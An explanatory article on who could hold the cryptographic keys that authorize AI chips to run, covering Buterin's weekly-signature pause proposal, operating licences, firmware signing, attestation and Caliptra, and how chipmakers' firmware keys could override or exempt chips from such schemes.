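# Chipmakers and Industry Consortia as Holders of AI Compute Authorization Keys

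## What a compute authorization key is, and why companies may end up holding it

A compute authorization key is a secret cryptographic key used to sign permissions that let AI chips keep running. AI chips are processors for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Some proposals for limiting dangerous AI would make these chips depend on a signed permission that expires, so the key's holder could switch off much of the world's AI computing power ("compute") by not signing new permissions. Choosing a holder is difficult because companies design the chips, write the software inside them and run the data centres that house them.

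### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed one such design in *d/acc* (2025), an essay named after his programme for speeding up defensive technologies without giving central authorities more power. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain an extra trusted chip and would run only if that chip received a signature every week from each of three "major international bodies", at least one of them with no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

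Three out of three is an example of a quorum, a rule that at least k of n named signers must sign before a permission is valid (k-of-n for short). Any k signers together can keep the chips running, and any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by not signing. Under 3-of-3, any one signer could halt every chip in the scheme, and so most of the world's AI compute, whether deliberately or by losing its key or missing a week. Under 2-of-3, it would take two signers failing to sign. Anyone considering giving a key to a company therefore needs to know which rule applies.

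The signatures would also be device-independent, meaning that a signature that works on one machine works on all of them. The signed message would contain no serial number or customer name, only something like "all covered hardware may run this week". As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the hardware could demand a zero-knowledge proof (a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. This would prevent the signers from secretly giving a signature to a favoured user.

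Buterin wants the signature to cover every device because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military and the corporations that work closely with it. Unlike a legal order to shut down, such a signature allows no exemptions unless someone tampers with the hardware, and he suggests random inspections to catch that.

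He wants the scheme to allow a soft pause, a temporary and deliberate cut of 90–99% in the world's available AI computing power. It would last one to two years and come at a critical moment, such as the first signs that a near-superintelligent system is doing things that risk catastrophe. He thinks a cut of that size could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle against a runaway system, and that a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He would deliberately leave the remaining 1–10% alone, because going after it would mean kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

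He would start by making people liable for the damage their AI does: users above all, then the firms that deploy or develop the systems, and perhaps the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks. He would turn to the hardware pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He calls both measures stopgaps, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

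Buterin returned to the pause on 17 December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* covered the exchange, and Brenda (2026), in *Vitalik*, reproduces the X post in which Buterin listed points for and against. He wrote that a slowdown would be good, but that it would be more useful to have the "capability to cut available compute by 90-99% for 1-2 years" at a more critical time. Brenda's article is dated March 2026, which may be why the remark is sometimes dated to that year. His points give the size and length of the cut but don't mention the signatures.

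By November 2026 Buterin had warmed to the slowdown itself. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports that he wrote on 8 November that slower growth of giant data centres seemed "quite net good", partly because better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. By the same reasoning, any hardware pause can work only for a limited time, because better algorithms let people do more with the compute that escapes the cut. The January 2025 essay is still the source to use for the signature scheme.

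### Signatures, firmware and attestation

The scheme uses digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message.

A toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, shows the trick. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key the number 7. To sign the number 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

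4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it by raising it to the 3rd power:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the original message.

With numbers this small, an attacker can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key in a minute. Real RSA keys have six hundred digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to split numbers of that size. Real systems also sign a short digest of the message instead of the message itself. The digest is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the message changes.

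A chip that checks permissions needs to store only public keys, so it contains no signing secret for a thief to extract. Whoever writes those keys into the chip, normally the manufacturer, decides whose permission counts.

The code that checks for authorization is part of the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls how it runs. An owner who could load altered firmware could delete the check, and the usual protection against this is secure boot. When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. That program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware against a public key in permanent storage and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Each stage then checks the next in the same way. The secret key that produces these signatures, called the firmware signing key, normally belongs to the chipmaker and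 is separate from the authorization key. The authorization key is used to permit the chip to run for another week, say, while the firmware signing key determines what code the chip will accept as genuine, including the code that checks for the weekly permission.

Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware, because the old signature is still valid. The owner could go back to a version that predates the licence check or has a known bug. Rollback protection prevents this with a version counter that can only go up, often a row of tiny fuses that the chip burns one at a time. The chip does not load firmware with a version number below the counter.

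Attestation lets a remote party check whether all this is in place. It is a signed report in which a chip proves its identity and which firmware it is running. The remote party sends a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old report. The chip combines that number with a digest of its firmware and signs the result with a private key unique to that chip. The remote party then checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, usually by relying on a certificate from the manufacturer. Even an inspector from an international body would therefore, in practice, be relying on the chipmaker to vouch for the chip.

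*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives examples of such mechanisms already in everyday use: iPhones use them to keep out unauthorized apps, Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

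### The operating licence

CNAS published that report a year before Buterin's essay and for a different purpose. It wanted to enforce US export controls, which limit who may buy advanced chips, even after the chips had left the country, because smugglers were already moving them. It proposed operating licences, signed messages that each allow a chip a set time or amount of computing, after which the chip needs a new one. A dedicated security module on each high-performance data-centre chip would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the licence was current. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. CNAS would have chips blocked if, for example, the owner had obtained them in breach of export rules or a user had refused a legally required verification.

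| | Buterin | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Three major international bodies, at least one without military ties | "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" |
| What a permission covers | All covered devices at once | A single chip, if the designers so choose |
| How long it lasts | One week | A limited period, then renewal |
| Which hardware | Industrial-scale AI hardware | Mainly data-centre AI chips under export control |
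| Purpose | A worldwide soft pause | Export enforcement first, international agreements later |

The difference in the second row affects the holder's power most. Buterin's signers can only stop everyone or no one, whereas the holder of a key that issues chip-specific licences can stop a single customer or country. Export enforcement needs that selectivity, but Buterin set out to prevent it. He objects to export controls because they rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and would rather limit everyone equally.

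No deployed AI chip is known to need a signature of either kind to keep running, though the evidence is indirect. CNAS found in January 2024 that AI chips had some but not all components of the architecture it proposed. Hardware operating licences already existed in some commercial settings, it noted, but commercial versions of these technologies were generally not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to finish the work. Had they started at once, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028, so one of them may already have the parts ready. But the proposals of late 2026 still treat limits inside the chip as something governments would have to bring about.

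One of those proposals would not need a weekly signer. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan for a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Because the limit is built into the circuits, nobody would have to renew an authorization. Existing AI services could continue, whereas Buterin's pause would stop people from running models as well as training them.

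The plan could still end up needing an authorization key. Wesley Holliday, one of the plan's two authors, told Nautilus that the chips could run only approved models. Someone would then have to approve the models, and the chip would need a way to recognise the approval, most likely a signature. The two also describe, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, chips with a single approved model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) built into the hardware. Those chips would need no key after leaving the factory, so the party to watch would be the factory's owner.

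### Where companies come in

Buterin names no companies in his scheme. He leaves open who would make the trusted chip and write its firmware, and how the signatures would reach the hardware each week. CNAS names the manufacturer first and puts the regulator in brackets. It also expects the firms that build and sell AI chips to do most of the development work, and suggests that early versions of the licence could reach exported chips through a firmware update. Normally only the chipmaker can sign such an update, and it could presumably remove the licence check the same way.

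Because of that possibility, it helps to distinguish the official holder of an authorization key from the de facto key holder, who can in practice grant, withhold or bypass authorization, whatever the formal rules say. In Buterin's scheme, three international bodies might hold the only authorization keys while a company with the firmware signing key kept final control over authorization. The company's home state, meaning the government with legal power over its headquarters, staff and exports, might in turn be able to order the company to use that control.

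Buterin has given one hint of how he might regard a corporate key holder. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued on 1 December 2026 that a closed race to superintelligence could centralize decisions about advanced AI, even if safety-minded laboratories led it. He was talking about firms that build models, though, and the argument may not apply to chipmakers, whose position is different.

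A designer who takes the problem seriously can give industry one of three roles. Under exclusion, no chipmaker, cloud provider or industry body holds an authorization key, and public or other independent bodies do all the signing. Under the one-signer position, a company, or a consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety), holds one of several keys, and a quorum requirement prevents it from authorizing chips alone. Under the technical-service position, companies build the hardware, maintain the firmware and deliver the licences, but others decide whether to sign.

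## List the controls that companies already have over AI chips

Which of the three roles suits industry depends partly on the power companies already have. Companies hold several controls related to compute authorization, though no deployed AI chip is known to need a signed permission to keep running. Some of these controls act on the chip and others on the person using it.

The last column is in the table because a chip's owner can always unplug the network cable. A control that needs a connection can't restrict an owner who does this unless the chip stops working on its own when disconnected.

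| Control | Who holds it | What it can stop | On a chip with no network connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | The chip's designer | Altered firmware from loading | Works, but new firmware has to arrive by hand |
| Attestation | The chip's designer, which issues and revokes the certificates | Nothing directly; other people may refuse to use a chip that fails | The chip can still sign a report, but the verifier's revocation list may be out of date |
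| Nvidia virtual-GPU licences | Nvidia | Full-speed use of a GPU that several virtual machines share | Works if the customer runs a licence server on site |
| Intel On Demand | Intel | Optional features of a server processor | Works, because the processor stores its activation |
| Nvidia Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia, with the customer's cooperation | Nothing | Does not work |
| Account suspension | The cloud provider | A customer's use of rented chips | Works, because the provider controls the building and the power |
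| Caliptra | The chip's vendor and its owner together | Firmware that lacks either one's signature | Works |

### Firmware signing

The firmware signing key is the most basic control in the table because every other check on a chip either runs as firmware or relies on it. Nvidia has required its own signature on parts of its GPU firmware since the mid-2010s. On newer cards, the component that sets the clock speed accepted only firmware that Nvidia had signed. As a result, cards using Nouveau, an open-source driver written by volunteers, ran far below full speed for years, even though their owners had bought them outright.

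AMD's chips contain a small security processor that checks AMD's signature on the firmware before the rest of the chip starts. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), an article on hardware security in AI chips, lists Google's TPU v5p among the designs that rely on Titan, Google's security chip. Google designs both chips and runs the data centres that house them, so it almost certainly signs the firmware too, though this is an inference. Huawei presumably signs the firmware for its Ascend chips, but there is little independent evidence of how strictly those chips check it.

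The signing key does not let its holder stop a chip that is already running genuine firmware. If Nvidia signed a new version with a licence check, owners could keep running the old one. Rollback protection would not prevent this, because the counter goes up only after the owner installs newer firmware. Chipmakers have much more power over chips they haven't shipped yet, since they choose the firmware that goes on them.

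A chip can check a firmware signature without a network connection because it already contains the public key. But without a connection, it can't receive notice that its maker has withdrawn a version of the firmware, so it will continue to accept that version's signature as valid.

### Attestation and revocation

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret from which the chip derives its private key. The manufacturer then certifies the matching public key through a chain of certificates. The company's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for the chip's key. *Caliptra*, a specification from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, calls security during manufacturing critical because a thief who copied the secrets there could impersonate the chips.

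More than one company may have access at that stage. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, says that Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Anyone assessing Google as a key holder would need to know which firm loads the secrets.

Nvidia also runs a service that checks its GPUs' firmware and configuration. According to Nvidia, software collects measurements of both, and the GPU signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service then compares the signed measurements with expected values, which Nvidia generates with each version of the GPU's startup firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. An inspector would therefore depend on Nvidia for both the certificates and the expected values.

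The manufacturer can also revoke a chip's certificate, usually by adding it to a public list or marking it invalid in a service that verifiers consult. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip would still compute as before. Revocation would matter only where someone requires chips to pass attestation. For example, a hospital might send patient records only to chips that pass, or an AI developer might release the decryption key for a model's weights only to such chips. An owner running its own models on its own chips could ignore the revocation.

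A chip can sign a report with no network connection. A person could first carry the verifier's random number into the building on a memory stick, then carry the signed report out the same way. This is slow, but fast enough for a weekly check.

### Licences that lapse

Nvidia's virtual-GPU licence is probably the commercial licence most similar to the operating licence. The virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one physical machine, share a GPU. Each virtual machine requests a time-limited licence from a licence server and then renews it. A machine that fails to get one runs normally for a short grace period, after which Nvidia's driver slows it down in stages until many applications no longer work properly. The machine returns to full speed once it has a licence again.

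Customers can renew licences through Nvidia's server on the internet or through a server in their own data centre, so a site with no outside connection can keep renewing. The driver, which is ordinary software on the host computer, checks the licence, and the GPU itself does not enforce it. A customer who gives whole GPUs to each job, as companies generally do when they train large models, can use Nvidia's standard data-centre driver without a virtual-GPU licence.

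Intel On Demand, introduced for Intel's server processors in 2023, let customers pay to turn on accelerators already built into the chip. Intel issued a signed activation for a specific processor, which checked the signature itself and recorded the result in permanent memory. After that, the processor did not need to contact Intel. One-off purchases did not expire, and the processor still worked without the extra features if the customer bought nothing. Intel also offered metered billing.

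These are general-purpose processors, not AI chips, but they show that a company can sell hardware that enforces a signed, chip-specific permission. An operating licence would have to combine Intel's hardware check with Nvidia's expiry date. It would also have to cover the chip's basic ability to run, which neither company requires customers to renew.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and has since made it generally available at no charge. The data-centre operator installs a small program, the agent, which collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors from its servers. The agent sends these to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia says the service also runs the attestation check described above, daily or on demand, but only on its Blackwell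 and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service offers monitoring without attestation.

Before the release, TRT World reported that, according to an Nvidia official, the software would estimate a chip's location by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the general method, which uses "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the landmark measures the delay.

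No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes t milliseconds to travel from a landmark to a chip and back, the chip is at most 150 × t km from the landmark. For example, if a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia and its reply reaches a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Hong Kong, roughly 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The real distance is normally well under the limit, because signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

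Without proof of identity, the operator could put a decoy computer near the landmark to answer for a chip in another country. Attestation prevents this because the chip must sign the reply with its internal private key. The time the chip takes to sign also counts towards the delay, and each unexplained millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but network congestion can delay a nearby chip's reply, so a slow one is weak evidence of distance. Smugglers can't fake a fast reply, so they would do better not to answer. A system meant to catch them therefore has to treat a missing reply as suspicious.

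PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which draws on a Reuters report, says the tracking is about as accurate as IP geolocation. That method estimates a computer's location from its internet address, and it can usually identify the country but often not the city. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the system can pinpoint each GPU. But Nvidia's dashboard groups machines by the site where the operator enrolled them, so some of that precision may come from the operator's entries. Nvidia's account of the finished service covers attestation but does not mention the timing check based on signal delay, so it is unclear how widely that check is used. Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

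The network of landmarks would be cheap, at an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for worldwide coverage. The estimate, which Transformer cites from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip because its agent only reads data and the chip doesn't depend on it. If an owner removes the agent, the chips disappear from the dashboard but run as before. In its first announcement, Nvidia said the software cannot change a GPU's configuration and that Nvidia GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can check the claim about the software, but they can't check the claim about the GPUs in the same way because much of the GPU firmware is closed.

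For now, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers only a small part of what the company has sold. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (TechRadar) reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October 2025, so coverage is probably under 2%. It should grow, because Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud firms outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool, as *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports. Nvidia can require this without technical control over the chips those firms already have, because they want its next ones.

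### What cloud providers can switch off

A cloud provider can already cut off a customer without special hardware by suspending the account, shutting down the customer's virtual machines and canceling the passwords and keys that give access to them. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense was using. A customer can't avoid a shutdown by disconnecting the chips from the internet, because the provider owns the building and controls the electricity.

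This power covers most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These companies use some of that compute themselves (Meta mostly runs its own services), and switching off that part would shut down their own operations.

Customers who rent chips are far more exposed than those who own them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers. Those providers could halt most of the two companies' work within hours, which no chipmaker can do to a chip it has already sold. Most of the world's AI compute would keep running, however. One of Epoch AI's researchers guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents (each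 the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation.

Epoch AI found that Google holds more AI compute than any other company, mostly in its own TPUs. Google designs, owns and operates those chips, so no other company comes closer to being a de facto key holder for a whole family of chips. Its control may weaken as it sells TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* names Anthropic as one such customer from 2026. Google can't cut the power to a TPU in a building it doesn't run, although it would presumably keep the firmware signing key.

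### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra is an open security block that chip designers can build into their products, including processors, GPUs and storage drives. It checks the firmware and produces the signed attestation reports. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of presentation slides, lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding companies. The four make up Caliptra's technical committee, which settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can outvote the fourth. Anyone may contribute to the design or use it.

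Caliptra's firmware carries both the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures. In revision 2.1 of the specification, CHIPS Alliance explains that the manufacturer should be able to vouch that the firmware is genuine, and the owner should be able to ensure that the device takes only updates the owner has authorized. CHIPS Alliance calls this "dual signature verification of equal imposition". According to its documentation, the firmware file's header contains two manufacturer signatures, one conventional and one designed to resist future quantum computers, as well as the owner's public key for checking the owner's signature.

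This is a two-of-two quorum for firmware changes, so neither the owner nor the vendor could add or delete a licence check without the other's signature. A government that planned to introduce operating licences through a firmware update, as CNAS suggested for exported chips, would need cooperation from the chipmaker and every owner. If the licence check were already in the firmware when the chip left the factory, the same rule would help stop the owner from removing it.

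The protection the two signatures provide depends on how the chip designer uses Caliptra. Caliptra 2.x can either control secure boot for the whole chip (subsystem mode) or record and report what the chip loads while other parts of the chip handle updates and recovery (passive mode). A vendor could therefore advertise Caliptra and still keep sole control over the firmware that runs the AI workload. Caliptra also contains no operating licence, because its designers deliberately kept its scope small.

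### Which designers a 90% cut would need

Buterin's soft pause would remove 90–99% of the world's AI compute, and which chip designers would have to cooperate depends on their market shares. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. The shares below for firms other than Nvidia are calculated from its figures.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
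|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

A 90% cut is impossible if the designers who stay out hold more than 10%. Nvidia and Google each hold more than that, so either could prevent the cut by staying out. Together they hold about 87%, so they need one more firm. Adding AMD or Amazon brings the total to about 92%, and adding Huawei brings it to 90.1%, with almost no margin. A 90% cut is therefore possible without Huawei, the only Chinese company in the table. A 99% cut would need all five companies, because each holds more than 1%.

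The result is robust for Nvidia and Google, but less so for the third firm. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* hub, which uses the same unit, says that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If Google's true figure were 1.5 times smaller, it would still have about 15% of shipments and be indispensable. If Amazon's were 1.5 times larger, Nvidia, Google and AMD together would fall just short of 90%. Epoch is least confident about Amazon, so a careful plan would include both Amazon and AMD. The table also leaves out smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch.

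Companies' shares of the chips already in use look similar to their shares of one quarter's shipments. Epoch AI puts Nvidia at over 60% of total compute, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. More seriously, the chips already in use were built without a licence check. Epoch estimates that total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continues and, from some date, every designer builds the check into every new chip, the older chips would make up 30% of total compute after one year (1/3.3) and 9% after two (1/3.3²). Even then, it would take nearly two years before a pause could cut 90% of total compute.

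With only Nvidia, Google and AMD, which ship 92% of new compute, the wait t in years comes from

0.92 × (1 − 1/3.3ᵗ) = 0.90,

which gives a little over three years. Firmware updates to older chips could shorten the wait if their owners installed them. If growth slowed, the wait would be longer.

Relying on the chips' owners would avoid the wait. The five large firms that own 71% of AI compute could switch it off now, with no change to the hardware. Reaching 90% would take another 19 points from many smaller owners, some of them in China. Epoch AI estimates that companies there own about 5% of the world's AI compute.

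## Trace who could override the official key holders

The holder of an authorization key has final control only while nobody else can change what the chip accepts. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose rationing compute to AI agents through signed licences, and they treat whoever holds the signing key the chip trusts as the governing authority. But on the chips that could run such a scheme soonest, the chipmaker's firmware determines which key the chip trusts.

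### The licence check, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for an operating licence, called Offline Licensing because the chip needs no network connection. The owner can load each licence as a file. Petrie wanted a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. The design measures usage in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, because every AI chip can count them.

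A licence is a small file that states how many cycles it allows, which chip it is for and its own ID number. The regulator signs it. Petrie's example licence allows one chip 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, that lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days,

which is close to Buterin's weekly signature. The check works like this:

1. The chip powers on, and secure boot confirms that the chipmaker signed the firmware.
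2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. It accepts one only if the licence names this chip, has a higher ID number than any licence the chip has used before, grants a sensible amount and carries a signature that matches the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for more and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its ID number, so that the owner can't use it again, and adds the cycles to a meter.
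5. The meter counts down while the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Recording used licences may be difficult on existing chips. The safest place is the kind of one-way fuse used for rollback protection, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, weekly licences for five years would need 260 bits. He suggests longer licences as one solution. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number at each start, which the regulator would sign and return.

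Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features the design needs. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could support licensing within a year.

### What the chipmaker's signature can undo

Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key inside the firmware file, where the chipmaker's signature stops an owner from changing it. But the chipmaker can sign any file it likes, so it could replace the regulator's public key with one of its own. The chip would then reject the regulator's licences and accept the chipmaker's.

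The manufacturer could also leave the key alone and delete the check, freeze the meter or skip the step that records used licences, so that one licence would last forever. Counting something other than clock cycles would not prevent this. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body sets quotas of arithmetic operations, but the manufacturer still has to provide the firmware or hardware that counts them.

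The chipmaker has this power because of a sound security practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires the AI chips that hold the most sensitive model weights to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has taken over the host computer. The standard is meant to keep out thieves, and it relies on the manufacturer being trustworthy.

Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signature gets the same power. Petrie says this could happen if someone steals the firmware signing key, or if an employee creates modified firmware or slips a backdoor into an official version. He suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence in case one regulator's key leaks, but that would not protect against a leak of the chipmaker's key.

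### Counting signatures with and without the chipmaker

Under a k-of-n rule, stopping the chips takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves only k − 1 signers, one short of the number required.

| Rule | Signatures that keep chips running | Refusals that stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 (Buterin's proposal) | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6-of-9 (the two-thirds rule that Petrie mentions) | 6 | 4 |
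| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes it harder to authorize chips also makes it easier to halt them. The last row illustrates an option from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. Chips would then stop only if all those states refused.

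Suppose that one company alone signs the firmware. Its chips run if k of the n signers agree, or if the company signs a version without the check and the chip's owner installs it. The second route needs no approval from the n signers, so raising k or adding signers doesn't block it. Stopping the chips still takes n − k + 1 refusals, but it also requires that the company not sign such a version or that the owner not install it. An owner facing a shutdown of billions of dollars' worth of hardware would have a strong reason to install it.

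An illustration with invented odds shows how much this weakens a careful quorum. Suppose seven bodies hold keys under a 5-of-7 rule, each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least five keys is about

21 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸,

or roughly 1 in 15 million. If the firmware signing key also has a 2% chance of being stolen, the thief's chance of getting round the licences by that route is 1 in 50.

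The company can exempt only chips it designed, but for the largest designers that is enough to defeat a soft pause. Consider the chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025. If Nvidia exempted about 15% of its own chips (10 ÷ 65.5) and every other chip stopped, more than 10% of the compute would stay on and the 90% cut would fail. Google would have to exempt about 46% of its TPUs (10 ÷ 21.6), but it owns most of them, so it would not need to find another owner willing to cooperate.

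### Stopping an owner who refuses updates

The chipmaker has much less power to stop chips. Without the signers' agreement, it could do so only by persuading owners to replace their old firmware with a version that halts the chips.

A government introducing licences has the same problem. Petrie would prefer regulation that compels owners of existing chips to update, if possible. Failing that, he suggests making the update a condition for favourable treatment in future export applications, or for keeping the warranty. Each chip would then attest that it had installed the update and moved its version counter forward, so the owner couldn't return to the earlier version. An owner who needs no more chips and no warranty could ignore these conditions.

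Chipmakers could still interfere indirectly if they delivered the licences, by holding up ones that the regulator had already signed. Petrie would keep them out of licensing decisions, but he suggests that they could deliver approved licences from their existing servers to save the regulator work. The regulator could easily get around a delay by publishing the licences itself or emailing them, because the signature is valid however the file arrives.

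### Exempting one customer from a pause

Buterin's weekly signature can prevent favouritism only if every chip checks it in the same way. During a pause, a chipmaker could sign firmware that skips the check and give it only to its own government's military. It could also sign one version for everyone that lists the ID numbers of chips that always pass the check. Either method would let some chips run while the rest stood idle, without anyone forging a signature or issuing a licence.

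A cut could look successful despite such an exemption. With about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, leaving 1 million on for a single customer would still cut the total by about 94%. That customer would then have most of the large-scale AI compute still working in the world.

Buterin's other safeguards do little against a chipmaker that alters its own firmware to exempt chips from authorization. The firmware is supposed to check for proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, and the altered version would skip that check. Random inspections for tampering would find nothing because the firmware would be the chipmaker's own. Attestation would not help if the chipmaker supplied the expected values, because it could add the altered version to them. An inspector with a separate list of approved versions would notice the altered one, provided that the chip measured its firmware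 correctly.

Buterin specifies an extra trusted chip, which could prevent the chipmaker from overriding the check. This would work only if someone else controlled the trusted chip's firmware and the AI chip could not run without the trusted chip.

### Updates that need several signers

The obvious remedy is to apply the quorum to the firmware as well as to the licences. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) includes this. It would put a small processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that shows or resists tampering, to check that the chip's use follows agreed rules. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), included firmware that several parties sign and regularly renew. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research,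 sets out the update process.

Their program accepts an update once it has counted k valid signatures. The device computes a digest of the new firmware, then goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It ignores any from a party that isn't on its list or that it has already counted, and checks each remaining one against that party's public key.

For example, suppose the authorized signers are A, B, C, D and E, and k is 3. An update arrives with six signatures, from A, A again, F, C, D and E, but D's was made for an older version. The device counts A, skips the repeat, skips F because F isn't on the list, and counts C. D's signature fails because the digest is different. E's signature brings the count to three, so the device installs the update. Without the rule against repeats, A could have supplied all three signatures.

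If the device applies this rule to all firmware that can affect the licence check, a single company can no longer remove the check. Its vote, if it has one, counts the same as anyone else's. But the counting program has to run from somewhere the company can't change alone. If the company's ordinary secure boot runs first, the company can sign firmware that leaves out the counting program. The program should therefore be in code fixed in the silicon or run on a separate processor.

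Caliptra's two signatures look similar but would not prevent the override described above, because they come from the manufacturer and the owner, the two parties that would cooperate to get around a pause. Preventing it requires at least one signature from someone the exemption would harm.

The signers also need to know what they are signing. A digest identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does, so signers who see only the company's finished file would have to trust the company that it contains no hidden exemption. To check, they would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the same file. That is feasible for a small open-source program but much harder for the closed firmware of a whole GPU.

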